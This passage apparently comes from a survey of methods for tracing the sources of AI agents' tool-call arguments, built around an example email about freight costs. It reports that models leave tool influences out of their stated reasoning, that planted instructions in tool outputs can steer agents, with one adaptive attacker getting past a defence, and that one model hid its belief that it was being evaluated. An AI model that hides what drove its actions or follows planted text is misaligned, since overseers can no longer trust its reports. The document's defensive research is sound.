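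Asking for better explanations didn't reliably help. One system prompt told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. This widened the gap on four models and narrowed it on seven, where the gap is the difference between how well a model recorded the influence of user messages and of tool outputs. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording the influence of the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning made little difference.

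Reading the reasoning may not help a monitor much either. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers tailored to a preference. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer helped a little when the preference came from the user, but they found no clear improvement when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited in both cases but was less accurate overall.

A supplier's note beside Ruiz's name in the contact list would have reached the freight agent through a tool, and these models were least likely to record influences that came that way. The agent might then write in its explanation only that Ruiz is "the usual contact".

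## Where did each argument value come from?

An agent's stated reason for emailing Dana Ruiz may leave out what led it to choose her. The source of an argument's value is often easier to establish, because many values are copied from text that is still in the trace. An agent can also name the source when it writes the call, or write code that passes the value from one tool to the next. These methods work for F-118 and for the total of 412,300 euros. They are less useful for "1 July", which the model inferred, and for explaining why the agent chose Ruiz over Okoye.

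### Types of source

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, generate practice conversations for training models to use tools. Many failures in long conversations come from a wrong argument to the right tool, so their program declares a source for each argument before it fills in the value. It uses five tags, in which a turn means a user's message and everything the agent does before the next one:

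- `self_create`: the user supplies the value in the current turn.
- `prev_user_msg`: the user supplied it in an earlier turn.
- `prev_output`: it is a field in the output of a call from an earlier turn.
- `initial_state`: it was already in the environment, such as a database, when the conversation began.
- `fallback`: the declared source turned out to be unusable, so the program took a value from somewhere else and kept a note of the original source.

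In one example of a fallback, a search returned no usable recipient for a message. The program recorded this and took a valid user, USR005, from the initial state. With fallbacks turned off, it addressed the message to USR009, who didn't exist.

Tian and colleagues also measure how far a value has travelled:

```
L(v) = (turn that uses v) − (turn in which v first appeared)
```

The freight request is a single turn, so every argument in it has a length of 0 turns. If we count calls instead, F-118 has a length of 1, because call 1 returned it and call 2 used it. The total has a length of 2, because call 2 returned it and call 4 used it.

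A small model trained on the tagged conversations scored 30.4% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the same amount of data made without tags. When the program planned conversations without tags, 92% of them passed its checks, but no argument reused an output from an earlier turn. The tagged sources are reliable only because Tian and colleagues planned them in advance, which nobody does for a live agent's run.

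Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sort argument values by how easily someone could check them. They describe each value *v* as the result of a transformation *t* applied to a source *e*:

```
v = t(e)
```

Each argument value has a source and a transformation. The source is a piece of the conversation or a field in the tool's description. The transformation copies the source, changes its format or infers something new from it. For example, if the value is "1 July" and the source is "third quarter", the transformation infers the date by assuming calendar quarters.

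A program then assigns each value to the first of five paths that fits. A *visible* value appears in the part of the conversation shown to the checker. A *history-only* value appears only in the rest of the conversation. A *format* value matches after a change of format, and a *default* value matches a default in the tool's description. Any other value is *no-source*.

The table applies both schemes to the freight request. It treats each call as a turn and assumes that the checker can see everything.

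| Argument | Where the value came from | SAP tag | Derivation path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1, query: "freight" | The user's message | `self_create` | Visible |
| Call 2, file: F-118 | The output of call 1 | `prev_output` | Visible |
| Call 2, from and to: 1 July, 30 September | The model's inference from "third quarter" | None fits | No-source |
| Call 3, name: "Dana" | The user's message | `prev_user_msg` | Visible |
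| Call 4, to: Dana Ruiz | The output of call 3, which also named Okoye | `prev_output` | Visible |
| Call 4, text: "412,300 euros" | The output of call 2 | `prev_output` | Visible |
| Call 4, text: "third quarter" | The user's message | `prev_user_msg` | Visible |
| Call 4, text: "up 8%" | Unknown | None fits | No-source |

The email's text takes up three rows because one argument can have several sources. If the text were recorded as a single string, it would be labeled no-source, because the sentence doesn't appear earlier in the run.

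The two values that are most important to tell apart are "1 July", a sensible inference that may be right, and "8%", which the model may have made up. Neither scheme distinguishes them, because both are no-source and neither has a tag. The recipient, "Dana Ruiz", is visible and has a clear tag, so it looks as well founded as the total, although nothing in the run favours Ruiz over Okoye.

### Making the agent name the source

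The most direct way to record a source is to have the agent write it into the call. You, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLIFT*, train models to plan all their tool calls before any of them runs. Each argument is either a direct value or a reference to the output of an earlier call. A plan for the freight request would look like this:

```
[
  {"name": "search_files",
   "arguments": {"query": "freight"}},
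  {"name": "sum_column",
   "arguments": {"file": "(need_output_from_search_files)",
                 "from": "1 July", "to": "30 September"}},
  {"name": "find_contact",
   "arguments": {"name": "Dana"}},
  {"name": "send_email",
   "arguments": {"to": "(need_output_from_find_contact)",
                 "text": "(need_output_from_sum_column)"}}
]
```

An agent can write a false reason for an argument without affecting the call, but a reference to an earlier tool's output is harder to fake because the harness uses it to fill in the argument. For example, if an agent drafts an email with a placeholder that refers to a total from an earlier call, the harness replaces the placeholder with the real output. The reference then records where the total in the email came from.

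During training, the model earns a reward for each argument by comparison with a correct plan:

```
0                       if one plan has a reference and the other a direct value
1 or 0                  if both have references (1 if they are the same)
word overlap, 0 to 1    if both have direct values
```

A model that writes a plausible total where it should have written a reference therefore gets no reward, however close its guess is. You et al. compared this reward with one that only checked for exact matches. Among plans that used the right tools, the share of arguments with the wrong source fell on all five benchmarks, including a drop from 10.15% to 5.54% on one of them.

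The method assumes that each argument has a single source, a limitation that You and colleagues acknowledge. The email must combine the model's words with a number from call 2, which the format can't represent. The placeholder names only a tool, so `(need_output_from_find_contact)` doesn't show whether it refers to Ruiz or Okoye. Direct values all look alike, so "1 July" appears in the plan just as it would if the user had typed it.

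An argument value can also be wrong even when its source is correct. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to email a note to Alice and mentions her backup phone number. The trained model takes the note from the right earlier call and the number from the user's request, so both arguments have verifiable sources, but it sends the note by text message instead of email.

### Letting code carry the data

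An agent can also write a short program that calls the tools:

```
hits     = search_files("freight")
total    = sum_column(hits[0], "1 July", "30 September")
contacts = find_contact("Dana")
send_email(contacts[0], f"Freight cost {total} euros in the third quarter")
```

The program stores the result of `sum_column` in `total` and passes that variable to `send_email`, so the model never retypes the total. If the harness saves the program, a reader can trace `total` back to the call that produced it.

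CaMeL systematically records where each value came from. According to *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), it works out the expected flow of control and data from the user's request and enforces it with two models. One model writes a program from the request alone. The other reads tool outputs when the program needs information from free text, but it can't call tools. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the record of each value's source, so the links between calls are instrumented.

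This record would show which contact the program took but not why. It would also show that "1 July" was text in the program, so the model wrote it. A reviewer could list every value in the program that doesn't appear in the user's request. For the code above, that list would contain only the two dates and the choice of first entries. To report an 8% rise, the program would have to either call `sum_column` again for the second quarter or contain the figure as plain text, in which case the figure would be on the list.

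The record of a value's origin becomes less precise when the value passes through a model again. If `find_contact` returned a page of prose and the second model extracted a name from it, the interpreter could trace the name to the page, but not to a particular sentence.

The bigger drawback is inflexibility, since CaMeL has to plan how data will flow before it has any. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed 43.75% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 90.28% without it. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a benchmark of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed. CaMeL is better suited to the freight request, where the steps are predictable, than to a request such as "find out why freight costs went up".

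Analysts can also trace data through the tools' code without running it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) did this for 67 agent projects. It examined 23,866 operations that could have security consequences, such as running a command or writing a file, and found evidence that an outside input might reach 41.15% of them. The analysis stops tracing an input if the code replaces it with a fixed value. The remaining operations may not depend on outside input, or the analysis may have missed the connection, so the percentage doesn't measure accuracy. For call 4, this kind of analysis could show whether `send_email` delivers to the address in `to`, but not where the agent got the address.

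### A graph with a link for each argument

Most agents write their arguments as plain text, and someone has to work out the sources from the trace. Agent-Sentry, a security tool, combines this with a declaration from the agent. It adds fields to each tool's schema, much like ToolRegistry's reason field, in which the agent states the sources of every argument and whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated. It then draws a graph with one link per argument. For call 4, a truthful set of declarations would give these links:

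```
call 3  → call 4   [to: verbatim]
call 2  → call 4   [text: derived]
user    → call 4   [text: derived]
```

Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust these declarations, so they compare them with the text of the run. One check counts the arguments that appear word for word in the output of an untrusted tool, regardless of the source the agent declared. This detects a false source for a copied value, but it can't confirm the source of an inferred value such as "1 July".

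The graph also allows them to calculate how many untrusted steps lie behind a value. They call a tool untrusted if outsiders can write what it returns. The untrusted hop depth of an argument is the largest result from this rule across its sources:

```
0                                             if the source is trusted
1 + the largest depth among the arguments
    of the call that returned the value       if the source is untrusted
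```

Suppose that the company's drive holds invoices written by suppliers, so that `search_files` and `sum_column` are untrusted. The contact tool is trusted, as a similar tool is in Sequeira and Iqbal's own example. The depths for the freight request are then:

```
query of call 1    from the user                   0
file of call 2     from call 1 (untrusted)         1 + 0 = 1
text of call 4     from call 2 (untrusted), user   1 + 1 = 2
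to of call 4       from call 3 (trusted)           0
```

Agent-Sentry treats a depth of two or more as a sign that outside content may have passed through several steps before reaching an action. The freight email reaches that depth just because the agent added up invoices, so depth is only one of the 17 features that Agent-Sentry's classifier uses. A version with hand-written rules warns only if the depth exceeds the largest one in earlier ordinary runs.

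If someone classes `sum_column` as trusted because the company wrote its code, the depth of the email's text falls from 2 to 0, although the total still comes from the same invoices. This happens because the rule stops at the first trusted source. The recipient's depth is 0 for the same reason, even if a supplier wrote the note beside Ruiz's name. The graph still contains the link from call 1 to call 2, so an investigator should follow the links rather than rely on the depth.

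On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, the full system with a trained classifier allowed 96.4% of ordinary runs and blocked 96.8% of runs that an outsider had manipulated. These figures show that the graph is useful for security, but they count only which runs the system allowed or blocked, not how often the agent declared the right source.

### Following content through a finished run

NeuroTaint works on a log after the run has ended. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, adapted it from taint tracking, a technique that marks data from chosen sources and follows the marks through a program. They distinguish three classes of flow from a tool's output to a later call:

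- **Explicit content propagation:** the content is still recognisable in the arguments, perhaps in other words. The total of 412,300 reached the email this way.
- **Implicit control influence:** the output changed the call or its arguments, but none of its content appears there. A file that led the agent to prefer Ruiz without leaving a trace in the email would be an example.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the content passed through stored memory or came from an earlier session. If the agent had once saved a note that freight was "up 8%", the figure in the email would belong here.

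When an agent stores a note, NeuroTaint saves the source label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note. This works only if NeuroTaint was already running when the agent wrote the note.

To find explicit flows, it goes through four tests, from the strictest to the loosest. It first adds a unique random code to a tool's output and looks for the code in later arguments. Next it looks for shared text, using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that occurs in the same order in both:

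```
score = length of LCS / length of the shorter text
```

A score of at least 0.15 normally counts as a match. The threshold is low because arguments are often short, but short values can also match by accident. If we count in characters, "third quarter" and "1 July" share a space and a later "u", which gives a score of 2/6, or 0.33, even though the shared characters have nothing to do with dates.

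The third test converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The fourth does the same for small chunks of the source, so that it can detect one relevant sentence in a long page. If none of the four tests finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for an implicit flow, mainly by asking another model whether the agent would have made the same call without that source.

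Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a flow from a chosen source to a chosen call. The F1 score combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) with recall (the share of real flows that the tool reports):

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The baseline was FIDES, an information-flow control system that treats a path between two tools as strong evidence that content moved between them. Its precision was 0.505, which is about what guessing would achieve, since exactly half the scenarios contained a flow. This supports the warning from work on provenance graphs that an output's presence in the model's input is weak evidence that the model used it.

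The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three classes of flow it is built to detect, while FIDES is built to enforce rules during a run. On two older security benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the systems performed almost identically. The new benchmark also labels whole scenarios, so the F1 of 0.928 doesn't measure how often NeuroTaint would find the right source for a particular argument.

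NeuroTaint found all 75 flows that left an exact code, shared text or a recognisable fragment, 75 of the 85 where only the meaning survived, and 37 of the 40 that required a judgement about influence. Most of its 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the call was on the same topic as the source, or where the model could have known the content already.

### Where matching breaks down

Text matching fails for a different reason with each kind of transformation. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words, so comparing meanings can often identify its source. But two texts on the same subject can have similar meanings even if neither came from the other. An email about freight will resemble every file about freight, including those the agent didn't use.

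A calculated value resembles the numbers it came from in neither wording nor meaning. For example, the agent could have calculated "up 8%" if it had seen totals for both quarters. A program could look for the source by dividing every number in the run by every other, but 20 different numbers give 380 such ratios, and some of them could round to an 8% increase by chance.

An agent may infer an argument value partly from something that isn't in the run, such as the start of the company's financial year. If the agent converts "third quarter" into dates, finding that phrase in the user's message identifies only part of their source. The dates could still be wrong if the agent assumed the wrong start to the financial year.

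A successful match can mislead too, as with the two composers born in 1685. If F-118 also listed Dana Ruiz as a supplier, the matching text alone wouldn't show which tool's output the agent had copied.

### The derivation gap

A developer might hand the whole problem to a model and ask it whether each argument is right. Ma and colleagues tested seven models as judges of this kind. Five were language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and two were scoring models that return a probability and no text. For each judge, they set the threshold at which it accepted 80% of all correct arguments, then compared its acceptance of correct values on different derivation paths:

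```
gap(path) = acceptance of correct visible values − acceptance of correct values on the path
```

A gap of 30 points could mean that a judge accepts 90% of correct visible values but only 60% of equally correct values on the other path. Ma and colleagues call this the derivation gap. These are the results for the main path on each of their three benchmarks:

| Path | Gap across the seven judges | Share of values on the path that were correct | Share of visible values that were correct |
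|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14 to 51 points | 77% | 75% |
| History-only | 56 to 81 points | 83% | 82% |
| No-source | 23 to 32 points | 45% | 97.5% |

The last two columns show whether a judge had good reason to be suspicious of a value. Defaults and history-only values were correct about as often as visible ones, so suspicion of them wasn't justified. No-source values were wrong more than half the time, which may explain part of that gap.

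The gap for history-only values may exist because the judge couldn't see the source, since Ma and colleagues had shortened long tool outputs in its input. When three judges received the full history instead, their gap on these values shrank by 38 to 63 points. But the full history didn't make them better at telling correct no-source values from incorrect ones. Missing text also can't explain the gap for defaults, because the tool description given to the judge always included the default.

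Ma and colleagues suggest that judges look for a statement of what the value should be and tend not to work it out. In one test that hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view, the AUROC of four judges fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

Evidence collected by matching text can mislead judges. In another test, Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong history-only values and showed the judges every passage in which each value occurred. Such passages exist for any value in the history, right or wrong, but they raised the average score from every judge. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

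In the freight request, a judge with this bias would be stricter about "1 July", which may be right, than about "Dana Ruiz", which appears in the output of call 3. Ma and colleagues didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so larger models may do better, but the gap didn't disappear as the judges grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

The paper's remedy, DeRef, has a separate model write the derivation first. This model reads the full history and the tool's description, but not the value that the agent proposed. It writes down the value it expects and where that value comes from, or reports that the history doesn't determine one. The judge reads this derivation before scoring the argument. With DeRef, the AUROC in the test with hidden sources rose to at least 0.98 for all four judges. For the recipient of the freight email, a good derivation would note that two contacts are called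 Dana and that nothing in the history shows which one is meant.

The judges also follow wrong derivations. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the text with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the benchmarks. This is a reason to be careful with sources the agent itself declares. If the log contains "recipient: Dana Ruiz, the usual contact for freight", a judge may treat that statement as the answer instead of checking it.

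### From source to fact to argument

AuthorityFlow, the system that Wang and colleagues built for *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, offers a way to handle values like "Dana Ruiz" that are easy to find but poorly supported. It doesn't link a value directly to the text that contains it. It asks which facts would have to be true for the value to be right, then looks for evidence for each one:

```
source → evidence → fact → argument
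```

A fact passes only if the evidence supports it and the source has the authority to settle it. An argument passes only if all its facts do. For two arguments in the freight request, the facts might be:

| Argument | Fact it needs | Evidence | Does the evidence support the fact? | May this source settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to: Dana Ruiz | The email should go to someone called Dana | The user's message | Yes | Yes |
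| to: Dana Ruiz | One contact is called Dana Ruiz | The output of call 3 | Yes | Yes |
| to: Dana Ruiz | The user means Ruiz | None | No | Nothing to check |
| from: 1 July | The user wants the third quarter | The user's message | Yes | Yes |
| from: 1 July | The company's third quarter starts on 1 July | None | No | Nothing to check |

Both arguments fail, and each failure points to a question the agent could have asked the user. A supplier's note beside Ruiz's name would count as evidence for the third fact but would lack the authority to settle it. AuthorityFlow fixes which sources may settle which facts before checking the proposed value, so the value can't influence those decisions. This is close to the authority link missing from the nine relations in the survey of provenance in agents.

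With AuthorityFlow, an agent completed 82.64% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.28% when nothing checked its arguments. Without the step that traces intermediate supporting facts, it completed only 56.94%, because evidence for the final value alone wasn't enough to justify many legitimate calls. Removing this step also slightly increased the share of runs in which an outsider's value got into a call, from 9.03% to 11.81%.

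A model builds the chain by inferring its links, so the quality of the links depends on that model. When Llama-3.3-70B did the checking instead of Qwen3.6-27B, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 62.50%.

The paper describes the chain as the one that actually produced the value, but its method can't establish this. AuthorityFlow checks whether the evidence supports the value, but it never reruns the agent to test whether the value depended on that evidence.

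## How can the cause of a call be tested without the agent's own account?

A developer can test what caused a tool call by changing one item in the agent's input, running the step again and checking whether the call changes. This counterfactual test doesn't rely on the agent's stated reason. But agents vary from run to run, the result depends on how the developer changes the item, and a long run contains too many possible causes to test them all.

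### The test as a difference in probability

Let *H* be everything in the model's input just before a call, and let *H′* be the same input with one item removed or altered. If *c* is the call we want to explain, the effect of the item on the call is:

```
effect = P(c | H) − P(c | H′)
```

The effect is 1 if the agent always makes the call with the original input and never makes it with the altered one. It is 0 if the change makes no difference, and negative if the original item made the call less likely. A developer can estimate both probabilities by running the step many times with each input. The harness has to stop each call before it executes, so that repeated runs don't send real emails, for example.

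Suppose the developer runs call 4 of the freight request 20 times with each version of the contact list:

| Contact list | Emails to Ruiz | Emails to Okoye |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz first (original) | 19 | 1 |
| Okoye first | 4 | 16 |

The effect of the original order on the choice of Ruiz is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. These estimates are rough, with 95% Wilson intervals (a standard range for a proportion) of 76% to 99% for the original order and 8% to 42% for the reversed one. But the intervals are far enough apart that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

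A few reruns would have been less informative. If the agent picks Okoye from the reversed list 80% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that three reruns will all give Okoye, and list order will then seem to fully determine the choice.

The result also depends on what counts as the same call. If *c* means any call to `send_email`, all 40 runs made one and the effect is zero. If *c* means an email to Ruiz, the effect is 0.75. The two definitions match the Trigger and Depend-on relations in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

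Other changes would test different things. Deleting the contact list would show only that the agent needed it, since the agent could hardly have emailed Ruiz without it. Deleting just Okoye's entry would show whether the agent picks Ruiz when there is no other candidate. A log of the result should therefore include the exact change.

### Scoring the history

The developer had a good guess about what to change. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search without such a guess. The method keeps the agent's action fixed and measures the probability the model assigns to it after different versions of the history. This requires access to the model's probabilities for a given text. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B both to produce the runs and to explain them.

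They first divide the history into components, such as a user's message, a thought or a tool output, and reveal them to the model one at a time. If *a* is the action, each component's score is the gain in log-probability when it appears:

```
gain(i) = log P(a | components 1 to i) − log P(a | components 1 to i−1)
```

Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 1% to 100%.

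They then split the highest-scoring components into sentences. Each sentence gets one score for how much the action needs it and another for how far it suffices by itself:

```
drop  = log P(a | history so far) − log P(a | history so far without the sentence)
hold  = log P(a | the sentence alone) − log P(a | history so far)
score = drop + hold
```

Here "history so far" ends with the component that contains the sentence.

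For the freight email, the contact list would probably have a large gain, because the name "Dana Ruiz" doesn't appear before it. Ruiz's entry would probably score highest within the list. The method would identify where the name came from but miss the effect of the list's order, because it never tests a history with Okoye first.

Qian and colleagues built eight cases. In one, a family finance assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described ignoring the assistant's advice and buying an expensive laptop. In the highest-scoring sentence of that message, the user said the laptop had helped them earn $800. In another case, an outsider's email made the agent leak the user's Amazon address data, and the instruction planted in the email scored highest.

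Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a method that only removed sentences. However, the annotators were also inferring causes from the text, so their agreement with the method on a few clear cases doesn't establish that it finds causes.

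### The same score on longer runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. Its benchmark contains 1,351 runs, the longest with 97 components. The agent did what the user asked in 409 runs, did something unsafe in 532, and refused an unsafe request in 410. Each run has one labelled primary cause, and some of the unsafe runs also have labels for the intermediate steps.

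They tested the gain score from *The Why Behind the Action* and a leave-one-out score, which removes one component from the full history and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes. The table gives the share of runs in which each score ranked the labelled cause first:

| Behaviour | Gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
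| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The scores disagree partly because they treat repeated information differently. If the agent restates a user's request in a plan, the request gets the gain because it came first. But removing the request may have little effect, because the plan repeats it.

Distant causes were much harder to find. The leave-one-out score ranked the labelled cause of an unsafe action first in 85.2% of cases where the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 36.8% of the others. Across the benchmark's three sources, the three components it ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that had spread an attacker's influence. An investigator would usually care more about the attacker's influence, because the unsafe action is already easy to see in an ordinary log.

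These scores also measure agreement with labels, not with counterfactual tests. Chen and colleagues used a language model to help write the labels, then checked them with a program, a model and human reviewers. They acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

### Driven by the user or by the data

For security, it may be enough to know whether outside data drove a call, without identifying the sentence responsible. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides calls into two classes. A call is *intent-supported* if the user's task justifies it, given the run so far, and *observation-driven* if it requires more influence from untrusted tool outputs than the task warrants.

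They make this distinction measurable by imagining a context *H₀* in which tool outputs still supply facts but can no longer steer the agent. The control effect of the outputs on a call is:

```
control effect = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H₀)
```

Suppose a supplier's note in the contact list raises the probability of an email to Ruiz from 20% to 95%. The control effect is then log(0.95 / 0.20), or about 1.56. A value near zero suggests that the call is intent-supported.

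Nobody can construct *H₀* exactly. Building it separately for each call would also be circular, because the developer would first have to know which text caused that call. AttriGuard therefore weakens every tool output in the same general way. A model rewrites structured data as plain sentences and turns commands into statements about what the text contains. At the strictest setting, the model also weakens arguments that an action is necessary. The note "use for all freight reports" might become "the text states that freight reports go to Ruiz".

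When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard gives the same model the same past actions with the weakened outputs and checks what it proposes. Keeping the past actions fixed keeps the two runs from differing for unrelated reasons. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool and arguments both match, it allows the call. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

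He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which outsiders plant instructions in tool outputs. AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to zero. Without a defence, the strongest of these attacks succeeded about 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Runs took about three times as long with AttriGuard, and Llama-3.3-70B completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks instead of 59.8%. Long tasks were affected most, because every legitimate call has to pass the test.

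They also let an automated attacker with knowledge of the defence try up to 200 versions of the planted text on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama-3.3-70B. Every successful attack was meant to make the agent visit a website, which the planted text presented as a source of further information. An agent might reasonably visit such a site as part of the user's task, so the call passed the test.

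AttriGuard would probably allow the freight email. If the agent chose Ruiz because she was first in the list, she would still be first in the weakened list, and the second run would probably choose her too. If the agent chose her because of the supplier's note, the second run might choose Okoye. But the model that settles such differences receives only the user's task and the competing calls, and "Send the figure to Dana" fits both recipients.

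### Models that read the trace

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that when a language model reads a trace and labels what went wrong, the label can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. This method takes less work than running a counterfactual.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp take their example from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Among 9,199 runs with a successful attack, 84.9% had received the attack in a response from a service, and most of the rest in a local file. These runs alone could make service responses look especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack that way to begin with. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The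 interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

A reader can still help an auditor find relevant parts of a trace if the question is clear. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one action can have several correct sources. For the freight email, the answer to "Where did the recipient's name come from?" is the output of call 3, and the answer to "What led the agent to send an email?" is the user's request. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the source of an argument, the spread of a failure or the origin of unsafe behaviour.

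Their system uses three small open models, which need not include the agent's own. Each compares the real action with an alternative that omits the part being investigated, such as proceeding without committing to a recipient. It then measures how sensitive its preference between the two is to each part of the history, giving more weight to text that resembles the question. If all three models rank the same step as most important, the system returns it. Otherwise, another model selects from their top candidates.

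The system found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the commercial models that read the whole trace, found it for 60.4%. Each small model needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while the methods that repeatedly alter the input needed about 41 to 64 forward passes.

Liu and colleagues also changed the question while keeping the run and action fixed. They averaged 1 divided by the rank of the correct source, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With the new question, the score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355, and the score for the new question's own source was 0.695. The system was therefore responding to the question and not just picking out parts of the history that looked important.

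They say they identify only the visible basis for the agent's action, not its cause inside the agent's model. One of their results fits this limit. On runs by open models, some of the small models ranked sources better than the agent's own model did, even though they agreed with its actions less often. If the scores measured what caused the action, we would expect the agent's own model to have an advantage.

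Each benchmark question also has exactly one labelled source, so the benchmark can't test whether the system would correctly answer "nothing in this run" when someone asks what identified Ruiz as the right Dana.

### Replaying a step

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test corrections to find the step that caused a run to fail. A model that knows the right answer proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns everything after it. They label the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed as the "decisive error". They also damage steps in successful runs, and if the run then fails, they label the damaged step as the error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled examples, which they used to train a small model to find such errors from the trace alone.

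A successful correction shows that changing a step could have saved the run, but the original step wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agent could have avoided the wrong recipient by asking for job titles in call 3, but looking up "Dana" was a reasonable start. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a related weakness. It tries several corrections to a step and holds the step responsible if even one leads to success. If the agent's behavior varies from run to run, trying more corrections makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance.

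*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for this variation by running each change many times and reporting confidence intervals. Temperature controls the randomness of the model's output, but setting it to zero doesn't remove the variation. A provider's servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which can change how calculations are rounded.

Shah's basic test has the same model choose a step again, rather than correcting the step. The model also redoes everything after that step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important just because a crucial later decision was made again too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would.

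This test would miss the cause of the freight email. Given the original list, the agent would choose Ruiz again in 19 of 20 runs, and one different result is too few to distinguish from no effect. The test finds decisions that could easily have gone the other way, but it misses mistakes the agent makes consistently. To find those, the developer has to alter the input, which Shah's software also allows.

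### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic has tried to read what a model is computing when it acts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

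When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. For call 4, a description of the activity just before the model wrote "Ruiz" might include the fact that she was first in the list. That would be a useful lead even if the agent mentioned only a "usual contact" in its stated reason.

But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true to the model's reasoning. As with the probes of early decisions, the activations may contain information that had no influence on the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. The developer could do the same with call 4 by reversing the list.

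According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic wants such tools because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. As with probes, an outside auditor usually can't use these methods on a hosted model.

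### Causes that hide each other

A counterfactual test can also find no effect when there were two. Suppose the contact list has Okoye first, but an old message and a note in the list both identify Ruiz as the freight contact. Either is enough to make the agent choose her:

| Old message | Note in the list | Probability of choosing Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1.0 |
| Present | Removed | 1.0 |
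| Removed | Present | 1.0 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.2 |

Removing either item alone has an effect of 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so a developer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the call. The gain score would attribute the whole effect to whichever item came first. The "hold" score does better here because it measures each sentence by itself.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, also handles this case. It adds the items in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. The first item to arrive raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets:

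```
(0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4
```

Together they account for the full effect of 0.8. Shah uses the same method to divide blame between steps. In an artificial example where a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. The example had a known answer, but a real agent's run does not have one.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Ten items can be present or absent in 1,024 ways, so explaining one call takes 20,480 runs if each combination is run 20 times. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling the possible orders, which makes the estimates less precise.

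### Edited histories and real tools

Some alterations create a situation that would never otherwise occur. If the developer changes the recorded total from 412,300 to 398,000 euros, file F-118 will still contain the original invoices. An agent that checks the file again will find a contradiction and may behave strangely because of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend changing the history and the environment together, or restarting from before the event in question.

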